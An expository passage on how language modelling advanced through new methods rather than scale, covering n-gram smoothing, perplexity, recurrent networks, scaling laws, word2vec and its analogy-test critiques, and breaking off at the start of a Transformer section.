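# Breakthroughs in language modelling that came from new methods rather than scale

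## What separates a new method from more scale?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "mat" a higher probability than "although". Each unit it reads or predicts is called a token, which may be a whole word or part of one. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) dates the first significant statistical language model to 1980. For most of the time since then, language models ran unseen inside speech recognisers, translation programs and spelling correctors.

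Language models have improved through scale and through new methods. Scaling means using more training text, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computation without changing the method. A new method changes how researchers represent words, how they build the network, what they train it to do, or how they train it. The best-known new methods are word2vec, a 2013 technique for learning representations of words, and the Transformer, the 2017 network design that most current systems use.

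It is hard to separate the effect of a new method from the effect of scale, because a team with a new method often also uses more computation than its predecessors did. A method can also owe its value to scale, by letting people train on more text than they could before. The decades before 2013 illustrate the difference well, because people used an old method (counting word sequences) alongside a newer one (neural networks) and scaled up both.

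### Predicting the next word and scoring the prediction

Speech recognition is the simplest example of why these probabilities are useful. Many strings of words fit the same sound, so a recogniser looks for the sentence *s* that maximises P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s*), where *a* is the audio signal. The first factor measures how well the sentence fits the sound. The language model supplies the second, which is how likely anyone is to say that sentence. Since the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, a system that can predict the next word can score any sentence.

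The standard score for such predictions is perplexity: the number of equally likely options among which the model is, on average, choosing. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. For a test text of *T* words, to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\dots\times\frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

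If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the inverses are 4, 2 and 8, their product is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The perplexity is therefore 4, which means the model did about as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words each time. Measured in bits, the three words take 2, 1 and 3, so the average (the cross-entropy) is 2 bits and the perplexity is again 2² = 4.

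Perplexities are comparable only on the same test text and with the same vocabulary. Rosenfeld reports that a model trained on Dow Jones newswire text had twice the perplexity on Associated Press newswire text from the same period, although a human reader would hardly notice the change. His rule of thumb is that a 5% cut in perplexity usually makes no practical difference, 10 to 20% is noteworthy, and 30% or more over a good baseline is significant and rare.

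### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. With *n* = 3 (a trigram model) it uses the two preceding words, and its estimate is a plain ratio:

$$P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2 w_3)}{\text{count}(w_1 w_2)}$$

If the training text contains "the red" 1,000 times and "the red bicycle" five times, the probability of "bicycle" after "the red" is 0.005. The calculation uses no grammar or meaning. Rosenfeld remarks that the text might as well be a sequence of arbitrary symbols.

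Sequences missing from the training text are common even when that text is large. Rosenfeld reports that after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source had not appeared before. The ratio above gives each missing sequence a probability of zero, and a single zero in a test text makes the perplexity infinite. So every practical n-gram model needs smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the sequences in the training text and spreads it over the rest.

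Backoff is a common form of smoothing. If the corpus has no example of "the red bicycle", the model falls back on how often "bicycle" follows "red", and if that pair is missing too, on how often "bicycle" occurs at all. Katz smoothing, from 1987, does this and adjusts the probabilities so that they still sum to one. Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995, became the method that later ones were measured against. It improves the fallback estimate by counting how many different words a given word follows. "Francisco" may be frequent in a corpus, but it follows almost nothing except "San", so it is a poor guess in an unfamiliar context.

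Rosenfeld reported an informal estimate from IBM that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words of training text, and that trigram models would probably stop within a few billion. He concluded that even exponential growth in online text was unlikely to improve the models then in use by a significant factor.

Google's translation researchers kept adding text and made the sequences longer. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and built models with up to 300 billion distinct n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing took a lot of computation at that size, so they introduced a cruder method called Stupid Backoff. If the corpus contains the full sequence, the score is the raw ratio of counts. If it does not, the model drops the earliest word of the context, repeats the lookup, and multiplies the result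 by a fixed penalty of 0.4. The scores no longer sum to one, so they are not probabilities, but a translation program only has to rank candidate sentences. Brants and colleagues found that the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney as the training data grew.

Their result does not refute the IBM estimate, which concerned two-word and three-word sequences. Longer sequences have more possible forms, so observing them takes more text and storing their counts takes much more space. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the table of five-word counts for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with the sequence length *n*. For that reason *n* was usually capped at 5, and a 5-gram model ignores everything before the last four words.

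Seventeen years after the Google work, Liu and colleagues removed the limit on phrase length to find out what the old method could do with modern data. They replaced the table of counts with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the system can count a phrase of any length by finding the first and last occurrences, which takes under 20 milliseconds on average. To predict a token, the system finds the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and looks at what followed it there. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total.

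The prediction test used a 360-billion-token subset of the data, filtered to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The unlimited n-gram model was right on 47% of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model trained on the same data. Because both models used the same amount of text, the gain came from a change of method within the oldest family of language models.

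The same experiment also shows why counting did not win. In half of all cases, the longest match between the prompt and the 360 billion tokens was six tokens or shorter. Ordinary prose often stops matching anything in the corpus within a few words, and there are no counts for the longer sequence. Liu and colleagues did not compute a perplexity for the counting model alone, because it gives some words that do occur a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite. They mixed its predictions with those of neural models, which lowered the perplexity of every neural model they tried. But when they used the mixture to write text, it sometimes produced irrelevant words and drifted off topic, and they concluded that it was not ready to replace neural models.

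### Networks that learn from similar words

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues had identified the problem two decades earlier in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). A table of every ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would have about 10⁵⁰ entries, too many for any corpus to fill. Smoothing works around this by combining shorter sequences that did occur, but it cannot use the similarity between words. A training text containing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" more probable, because each word in the second sentence plays much the same role as its counterpart in the first. But an n-gram model treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so it cannot make this connection.

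Their remedy was to give each word an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word, learned so that words used alike get similar lists. In their experiments a list had 30, 60 or 100 numbers, for a vocabulary of the order of 17,000 words. To predict a word, the network looks up the embeddings of the preceding *n* − 1 words in a shared table and joins them end to end into one long vector *x*. It passes *x* through a hidden layer and produces a raw score for every word in the vocabulary:

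$$y = b + Wx + U\tanh(d + Hx)$$

Here *b*, *d*, *W*, *U* and *H* are parameters. Finally, the softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, to give positive probabilities that sum to one. Training goes through the corpus word by word and adjusts all the parameters, including the embeddings, to make the actual next word more probable. Because the output changes smoothly with the embeddings, training on one sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many similar sentences about dogs, rooms and running.

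With a vocabulary of 17,000 words, a context of four words, embeddings of 60 numbers and 50 hidden units, Bengio and colleagues' formula gives their network about 6 million parameters. A full table of five-word sequences over the same vocabulary would have more than 10²¹ cells. The network needs more computation than an n-gram model, though, because it has to score every word in the vocabulary to compute the softmax for each prediction, whereas an n-gram model only looks up a count or two. On two collections of text, the network improved significantly on the best n-gram models of the day, and it did better still when Bengio and colleagues averaged its predictions with those of a trigram model.

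This network still had a fixed window. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, removed it by using a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and maintains a vector of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network computes a new state from the current word and the previous state, then predicts the next word from the new state. In principle, any earlier word can affect the prediction, because it has left some trace in the state.

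A mixture of several such networks had about 50% lower perplexity than a state-of-the-art backoff model, which is a very large improvement by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb. In speech recognition, the number of wrong words fell by about 18% on a task drawn from the *Wall Street Journal* when both kinds of model had the same training data. It fell by about 5% on a much harder task, even though the backoff model had far more training data than the network. Both comparisons suggest that the gains came from the method rather than from more text. They don't rule out a role for more computation, and Mikolov and colleagues named the large amount of computation needed for training as the one respect in which their networks were worse than n-grams.

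Plain recurrent networks have a weakness of their own. The network rewrites its whole state at every step, so traces of early words fade, and so does the training signal that would teach the network to preserve them. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell *c*, and gates that control what happens to it. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at every token from the current word and the previous hidden state. The update is

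$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate *i* sets how much of the new candidate content *g* enters, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state *h*, from which the network predicts the next word. Consider "The keys that the man left on the table are". If some entry of the cell stands for a plural subject, then a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 can keep it almost unchanged from "keys" to "are". The older design would have to rebuild that information at each of the words between.

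Every recurrent network, including the LSTM, needs the result of step *t* − 1 before it can begin step *t*. This limits how much of a sentence a computer can process in parallel. The Transformer later removed that limit for training.

### Both families on one benchmark

By 2013 it was possible to compare the two families on the same data. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, released a public set of about 0.8 billion words of English with a vocabulary of 793,471 words. They had shuffled the sentences, so the benchmark cannot reward a model for using context from earlier sentences. At launch they published these results, among others:

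| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 1.13 | 0.4 hours on 200 CPUs | 87.9 |
| Katz 5-gram | 1.74 | 2 hours on 100 CPUs | 79.9 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1.76 | 3 hours on 100 CPUs | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network, 256 units, with 9-gram component | 20 | 60 hours on 24 CPUs | 58.3 |
| Recurrent network, 512 units, with 9-gram component | 20 | 120 hours on 24 CPUs | 54.5 |
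| Recurrent network, 1,024 units, with 9-gram component | 20 | 240 hours on 24 CPUs | 51.3 |
| Weighted mixture of models | n/a | n/a | 43.8 |

The best recurrent entry beat Kneser-Ney by 24%, but that gain can't all be credited to recurrence, and the table alone doesn't show how much can. Each recurrent network ran together with a second model that worked on sequences of up to nine words, and nobody reported results for the recurrent part alone. The entry also had more than ten times the parameters of Kneser-Ney and took 5,760 CPU-hours to train, against 300. Chelba and colleagues caution that the training times depend on the implementation and are not strictly comparable, but a factor of 19 is too large to ignore.

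The largest recurrent network got a weight of 0.61 in the mixture. Kneser-Ney, the best of the counting models, got only 0.06, while Stupid Backoff got 0.20 despite having the worst perplexity in the table above. A weak model can evidently improve a mixture if its errors differ from those of the other models.

The apparent size of such an improvement also depends on the unit. Going from 67.6 to 43.8 cuts perplexity by 35%, but it cuts bits per word by only 10%, from about 6.1 to about 5.5. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily misjudge how much changed.

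### Putting a number on a method

To distinguish gains due to new methods from gains due to scale, researchers need a common measure of scale. They usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for a Transformer is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

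One also needs to know what scale alone would have bought. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. A widely used form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*L* is the loss, the average of ln(1/*p*) over the tokens of a test text, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. *A* and *B* scale the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast that added loss shrinks as *N* and *D* grow. If *a* is 1/4, for example, sixteen times as many parameters halve *A*/*N*ᵃ. They don't change *B*/*D*ᵇ, so if the model grows while its data stays the same, the loss cannot fall below *E* + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

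Researchers fit the five constants to many training runs that all use the same method, so the formula separates scale from method fairly exactly. More scale means increasing *N* and *D* while the constants stay fixed, whereas a new method changes the constants or makes the formula inapplicable.

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. For example, if the new method reaches a perplexity of 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP and the old method needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same perplexity, the gain is 4.

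A new method has a scale-dependent gain if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. Suppose the reducible part of the old method's loss, *L* − *E*, falls as 1/*C*^(1/4), where *C* is compute in multiples of what a small reference model used. If a new method halves *L* − *E* at every size, the old method always needs 16 times the compute to match it. If the new method instead improves the exponent from 1/4 to 1/3, the gain is *C*^(1/3). That gain is 1 (no advantage) at the reference model's compute, 10 at a thousand times that compute, and 100 at a million times.

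The n-gram literature already had cases in which the size of the data or the model decided which method was better. In *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1999) found that Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, which takes a weighted average of predictions from long and short contexts, did better than Katz smoothing on small training sets and worse on large ones. Chelba and colleagues report that with 1.1 billion n-grams, Kneser-Ney smoothing had a perplexity of 67.6 and Katz 79.9, where lower is better. When they pruned both models to 15 million n-grams, Katz had the better score, 127.5 to 243.2, so testing only the pruned models would have led to the wrong choice for the full-size ones.

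The gain also depends on the measure. When Liu and colleagues added their n-gram index to Llama-2 13B, a neural model with 13 billion parameters, the mixture reached a test perplexity of 4.42, better than the 4.65 of the 70-billion-parameter version on its own. By that yardstick the index was worth more than a fivefold increase in parameters. Yet this is the kind of mixture that went astray when it had to write, so a user who wanted text would have gained nothing of the sort. (The index also has costs that a count of training FLOP leaves out, since it keeps 1.8 trillion tokens of reference text on disk.)

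The methods discussed so far helped by reaching the same score with less compute. A method can also help by making more compute usable, in which case the gain may not appear at small sizes. Stupid Backoff is a modest example. On equal data it was the worst of the three 5-gram models in the table, but it trained in 80 CPU-hours where Kneser-Ney took 300, and this kind of reduction in compute made it practical for Google to use a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

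The 2013 benchmark shows a clearer limit to scaling. It fixes the text, so an obvious way to use more compute on an n-gram model is to lengthen the sequences. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that, on the same data, increasing *n* from 5 to 8 lowered the perplexity of Kneser-Ney from 67.6 to 64.3, 63.2 and 62.9, while that of Katz got worse at every step. If the Kneser-Ney improvements kept shrinking at that rate, its perplexity would level off near 62.8. A longer Kneser-Ney model might therefore never match the recurrent hybrid's 51.3 on that text, however much compute it used, in which case the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. More text might have lowered the limit.

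For the recurrent networks, by contrast, each doubling of the hidden units, from 256 to 512 to 1,024, roughly doubled the training time and cut perplexity by about 6%, with little sign of levelling off. Three sizes are too few to fit a scaling law. Still, the hybrid's perplexity was 14% lower than the standard 5-gram model's at 256 units and 24% lower at 1,024, so a comparison at 256 units alone would not have shown that the lead grew with size.

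## What did word2vec do, and what did it change?

The network that Bengio and colleagues built learned its embeddings as a by-product of predicting the next word. Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, learns embeddings without building a language model. It still trains on a prediction task, but afterwards users need only the table of word vectors. Since the predictions didn't have to be good, the team could remove the parts of the network that required the most computation.

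*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec's two models, CBOW and skip-gram. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues) made skip-gram faster and more accurate.

### Two prediction tasks

CBOW (continuous bag-of-words) predicts a word from its neighbours. It averages the vectors of the four words before the missing word and the four words after it. It compares this average with an output vector for each candidate word and turns the results into probabilities. Then it adjusts all the vectors involved to make the correct word more probable. Unlike Bengio and colleagues' network, CBOW has no hidden layer. The average ignores word order, which is why the name includes "bag of words".

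Skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. At each position it picks a random distance *R* between 1 and a maximum *C* (10 in the first paper's experiments) and predicts each of the *R* words before and the *R* words after, one at a time. Adjacent words are always within range and distant ones only sometimes, so close neighbours have more influence. With a window of *c* words on each side, training maximises the average, over all positions *t* in the text, of

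$$\sum_{d=1}^{c}\big[\log p(w_{t-d}\mid w_t)+\log p(w_{t+d}\mid w_t)\big]$$

Every word has two vectors, *v* for when it is the given word and *v′* for when it is the word to predict. The probability of finding word *o* near word *i* is a softmax over dot products:

$$p(o\mid i)=\frac{\exp(v'_o\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{w}\exp(v'_w\cdot v_i)}$$

"Cat" and "dog" both have to predict words like "fed", "fur" and "vet". Training therefore pushes their vectors in similar directions.

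### Avoiding the sum over the vocabulary

The denominator again sums over the whole vocabulary, which can mean millions of terms for each prediction. The first paper avoids this with a hierarchical softmax, an existing technique that arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree. A word's probability is then the product of the probabilities of the left-or-right choices on the path to it. A vocabulary of a million words takes about 20 choices per word, and fewer for common words, which have shorter paths.

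The second paper introduced negative sampling, which replaces the choice among a million words with a series of yes-or-no decisions. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program draws *k* random words and trains the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It maximises

$$\log\sigma(v'_o\cdot v_i)+\sum_{n=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{w_n\sim P}\big[\log\sigma(-v'_{w_n}\cdot v_i)\big]$$

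where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a dot product into a probability that the pair is real. The first term grows when the real pair has a large dot product, and the second when the random pairs have small ones. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 random words for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones, so each prediction changes a handful of output vectors. They simplified an earlier technique, noise-contrastive estimation, which Andriy Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu used for a rival method in the same year. The simplification gives up that technique's link to the softmax probabilities, which a language model would need and a table of word vectors doesn't.

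The program draws the random words from a distribution *P* proportional to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4. It therefore draws a word that is 10,000 times as common as another only 1,000 times as often. Mikolov and colleagues chose the exponent by trying alternatives, and the choice later proved important.

They also threw away much of the text before training. Seeing "Paris" near "France" is informative, but seeing it near "the" is not, because almost every noun occurs near "the". The program deletes each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(*t*/*f*), where *f* is the word's share of the corpus and *t* is about 10⁻⁵. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses about 98.6% of its occurrences, while a word rarer than *t* loses none. On a billion words of news, this subsampling cut the training time of a model with negative sampling from 38 minutes to 14, and its accuracy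 on the analogy test described below rose from 59% to 60%.

### What removing the hidden layer saved

Mikolov and colleagues measured the cost of a model by the number of parameters that training has to access per example. In their formulas, *N* is the number of context words, *D* the length of a word vector, *H* the number of hidden units and *V* the size of the vocabulary. With *N* = 10, *D* = *H* = 500, *V* = 1,000,000 and a skip-gram range of *C* = 10, they give:

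| Model | Cost per training example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, full softmax | *ND* + *NDH* + *HV* | 502.5 million |
| Feed-forward network, hierarchical softmax | *ND* + *NDH* + *H* log₂*V* | 2.5 million |
| Recurrent network, hierarchical softmax | *H*² + *H* log₂*V* | 260,000 |
| Skip-gram | *C*(*D* + *D* log₂*V*) | 105,000 |
| CBOW | *ND* + *D* log₂*V* | 15,000 |

The hierarchical softmax, which already existed, accounts for the drop from 502.5 million to 2.5 million. Almost all of the remaining 2.5 million comes from the term *NDH*, the connections between the context vectors and the hidden layer. CBOW has no such connections and needs about 170 times less computation.

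Mikolov and colleagues wrote that the hidden layer is what makes neural networks so attractive, and that simpler models might represent the data less precisely. They chose the simpler models because they could train them on much more data. As far as they knew, nobody had trained the earlier designs on more than a few hundred million words, and the word vectors usually had only 50 to 100 numbers.

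### Results on equal data and on more data

To compare vectors, the team wrote a test of 19,544 analogy questions. A semantic question might be which word relates to Oslo as Greece relates to Athens, and a syntactic question might be which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". For the syntactic example, the program computes "biggest" − "big" + "small" using the words' vectors, then picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. The answer must match the expected word exactly, so synonyms are marked wrong.

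They first trained four models on the same 320 million words, with vectors of 640 numbers:

| Model | Semantic accuracy | Syntactic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feed-forward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The hidden layer gave no advantage on this test. More text can't explain the gains, because all four models were trained on the same text. More computation can't explain them either. The recurrent network took about eight weeks to train on a single CPU, while CBOW took about a day and skip-gram about three days, even with a larger set of 783 million words and vectors of 300 numbers.

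But Mikolov and colleagues had designed CBOW and skip-gram to do well at this kind of vector arithmetic. Word2vec was an advance in representing words, but it was a poor substitute for a language model. On a task closer to language modelling, choosing the missing word in a sentence from five options, skip-gram alone got 48.0% right, against 55.4% for a combination of recurrent networks. A weighted mixture of the two reached 58.9%, a record at the time.

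Having cheaper models, the team could ask what more data would buy. These are CBOW's accuracies on the questions that use only the 30,000 most frequent words:

| Numbers per vector | 24M words | 98M words | 391M words | 783M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| 100 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| 300 | 23.2% | 35.3% | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| 600 | 24.0% | 36.5% | 46.6% | 50.4% |

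With 50 numbers per vector, the last doubling of the text added less than a point, while with 600 it added almost four. Going from 300 to 600 numbers barely helped on 24 million words but clearly helped on 783 million. The scaling law in the previous section has the same property. Mikolov and colleagues observed that people were then training on fairly large corpora with vectors that were too short. Because the computation CBOW needs grows in proportion to both vector length and the amount of text, they could increase the two together.

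On 6 billion words of Google News, the feed-forward network with vectors of 100 numbers took 14 days to train on about 180 processor cores and answered 50.8% of the full test correctly. Skip-gram, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, took 2.5 days on about 125 cores and reached 65.6%. CBOW took 2 days on about 140 cores and reached 63.7%. The older network would have taken too long to train with vectors of 1,000 numbers. Skip-gram scored higher than the older network with about an eighth of the core-days, so its compute-equivalent gain on this test was probably more than 8. The exact gain is unknown because nobody trained the older network to 65.6%. The core counts are estimates because other jobs shared the machines.

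### What is wrong with "king minus man plus woman"

The best-known analogy is king − man + woman ≈ queen, which people often take to mean that the vectors contain a direction for gender. The result looks cleaner than it is because the standard programs don't allow any of the three input words as the answer, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in a parenthesis.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule that an answer can't be a word from the question, and ran the 2013 questions again on the standard Google News vectors. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. In most of the failures, the program returned the second word of the question, so that man is to king as woman is to king. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains that the step from "man" to "woman" is too different from the step from "king" to "queen" for the arithmetic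 to work, so the sum lands nearer to "king" than to any new word.

Excluding the input words from the possible answers can let a program answer an analogy correctly for the wrong reason. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that "scream" and "screaming" have very similar vectors, so adding the difference between them to "debug" hardly moves it. If the nearest neighbour of "debug" is "debugging", the program gets the question right whether or not the difference between those two words matches the difference between "scream" and "screaming". He proposed comparing every score with baselines that ignore the difference.

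*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) applied the man–woman difference to word pairs that have nothing to do with gender. The answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" was "apples", and the same method found the correct plural for 76% of the nouns. A pair of words can therefore fit the man–woman analogy without being related by gender.

This also affects a popular demonstration of bias, "he is to doctor as she is to nurse". The usual rule prevented the program from answering "doctor", and when Nissim and colleagues lifted that restriction, "doctor" was its answer. They think analogies are a bad way to measure human biases in embeddings, though they don't doubt that these biases exist, and other methods have found them.

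Some of the structure is real. *Analogies minus analogy test* used other measures and still found that pairs with the same relation differ in similar directions more often than chance, though the effect is weak. The 2013 comparison also remains partly valid, because all four models answered under the same rule. The accuracies can't show how often a model had learned a relation rather than merely placed the right word nearby. According to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), accuracy falls as the words in a question become less similar, as one would expect if many correct answers depend on the words already being close together.

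### The table of counts inside skip-gram

Word2vec's vectors came from a neural training procedure, but they are closely related to older vectors based on counts. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that skip-gram with negative sampling approximates a table that linguists had been computing directly for years.

Each cell of the table holds the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word *w* and a context word *c*, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Write #(*w*,*c*) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(*w*) and #(*c*) for the number of pairs containing each, and |*D*| for the total number of pairs. Then

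$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\times|D|}{\#(w)\times\#(c)}$$

The argument starts by collecting every term of the training objective that involves one particular pair. Let *x* be the dot product of the two vectors. The pair occurs #(*w*,*c*) times as a real example. If the program draws *k* random contexts for each real one, in proportion to their frequency, the pair also turns up about *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*)/|*D*| times as a fake. Its share of the objective is therefore

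$$\#(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives an *e*ˣ equal to the number of real occurrences divided by the number of fake ones. Taking logarithms,

$$x=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, with *w* in 1,000 of them and *c* in 2,000. They would occur together about twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, which is 20 times the number expected by chance, their PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0. With *k* = 5, there are about ten fake pairs of *w* and *c* for the 40 real ones, and the best dot product is ln 4, or about 1.4. Training pushes the dot products of all pairs towards these values at once, which amounts to factorising the table of PMI values, with ln *k* subtracted from each, into a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors.

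The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently. Vectors of a few hundred numbers are too short for that with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so training has to compromise, with greater weight on accuracy for frequent pairs. That compromise may be useful. Levy and Goldberg built a simple count table, with negative entries set to zero, that came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of skip-gram's objective. Skip-gram missed that value by 5.97% in its best setting and by as much as 39% in others. Yet skip-gram got 62.7% of syntactic analogies right, compared with 46.6% for the best count table. The table was slightly ahead on a mixed set, and the methods performed about equally well at judging how similar two words are.

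### How much of the advantage was tuning

A systematic comparison by Marco Baroni and colleagues in 2014 found that word2vec consistently outperformed count-based vectors, which was puzzling if the two approaches extract the same information. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, suspected that the advantage came from small design choices in the word2vec program (random window sizes, subsampling and the 3/4 exponent). Most of these have a counterpart for count tables, so the team could give both kinds of method the same options.

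They trained 672 sets of vectors on the same 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using four methods:

- a plain table of positive PMI values;
- the same table compressed to 500 numbers per word by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique from linear algebra;
- skip-gram with negative sampling;
- GloVe, a 2014 method from Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues, which fits word vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a correction for each, equals the logarithm of the number of times they occur together.

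To keep the comparison fair, they chose the settings on one half of each test and scored them on the other. The table below shows some of the results for a window of two words on each side. The first two columns give correlations with human similarity ratings, and the others give the share of analogies solved, with the input words excluded from the possible answers, as usual.

| Method | Similar words | Rare words | Google analogies | Syntactic analogies |
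|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI table | 0.732 | 0.457 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| SVD | 0.772 | 0.508 | 59.1% | 46.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.789 | 0.449 | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| GloVe | 0.720 | 0.389 | 66.6% | 59.1% |

No method was best on every task. Skip-gram kept a large lead only on syntactic analogies, and the compressed count table was well ahead on rare words. The best settings raised scores by more than 6 points on average over a plain configuration, often a larger gain than switching methods could give. Applying the 3/4 exponent to the PMI table raised scores by about 3 points per task by itself. Levy and colleagues concluded that the 2014 study had compared a tuned word2vec with untuned count models. They also found skip-gram ahead of GloVe on every task, the reverse of what GloVe's inventors had reported, and attributed the discrepancy to differences in settings, tests and training text.

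This is good evidence that neural training was not the main source of word2vec's accuracy at that size. Word2vec was still important, partly because several of the tuning choices were new methods themselves, even if papers mentioned them in passing or left them out. Speed also mattered. When Levy and colleagues moved to a corpus of 10.5 billion words, the tables of total counts took too much memory to handle efficiently. GloVe needed several days for one run, and skip-gram needed about half a day. A year earlier, Levy and Goldberg had expected counting to have the advantage, because a program can add up the counts once and then work from the totals, whereas skip-gram has to process every occurrence.

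On three of the six similarity tests, trying more settings on the small corpus helped more than using seven times as many words, but the larger corpus gave better results on both sets of analogies.

### Reusable vectors, and one vector per word

Mikolov and colleagues published code that could process billions of words an hour on one machine. They also published more than 1.4 million vectors for names of people, places and other entities, trained on over 100 billion words. Someone training a model on a few thousand labelled film reviews could now start from vectors that already placed "dull" near "tedious", so the model didn't have to learn this from the reviews. Other groups had released vectors before, but theirs had taken between a week and two months to train. A skip-gram model with far longer vectors, trained on some 30 billion words, took a day. The second paper had been cited over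 40,000 times when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave it the Test of Time award (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*).

Training on more text could not give word2vec separate vectors for different uses of a word, because it stores one vector per spelling. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about loans, and "read" has the same vector in the present and past tense. Each vector is a blend of all the word's uses in the corpus, weighted towards the common ones.

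Phrases were a related problem, because one can't work out the meaning of "Air Canada" from the meanings of "air" and "Canada". Mikolov and colleagues looked for pairs of words that occur together much more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and treated each pair as a single token. Repeating the procedure finds longer names, such as "Toronto Maple Leafs". On a set of analogies about phrases, accuracy was 66% after training on 6 billion words and 72% after 33 billion. But this method only covers combinations that recur, so it doesn't help to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", whose word vectors have the same average.

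Word2vec gives each word a single vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. To interpret a word in context, a program therefore needed a second network that took these vectors as input and learned how words affect one another from the task's own data. ELMo and BERT, both released in 2018, moved this work into the pretrained model, which computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the surrounding text.

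## What did the Transformer do, and what did it change?

The Transformer is a network that computes a new vector for each word from the words around it. During training, it does this for all the words of a text at once. Researchers at Google designed it in 2017 for machine translation, where the leading programs were then recurrent networks.

### Translating through a single vector

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French with two LSTMs. The encoder read the English sentence, and the decoder started from the encoder's final state and wrote the French one word at a time. The decoder was an ordinary recurrent language model, except that its predictions also depended on the English sentence. It received only a state of 8,000 numbers from the encoder, however long the sentence was.

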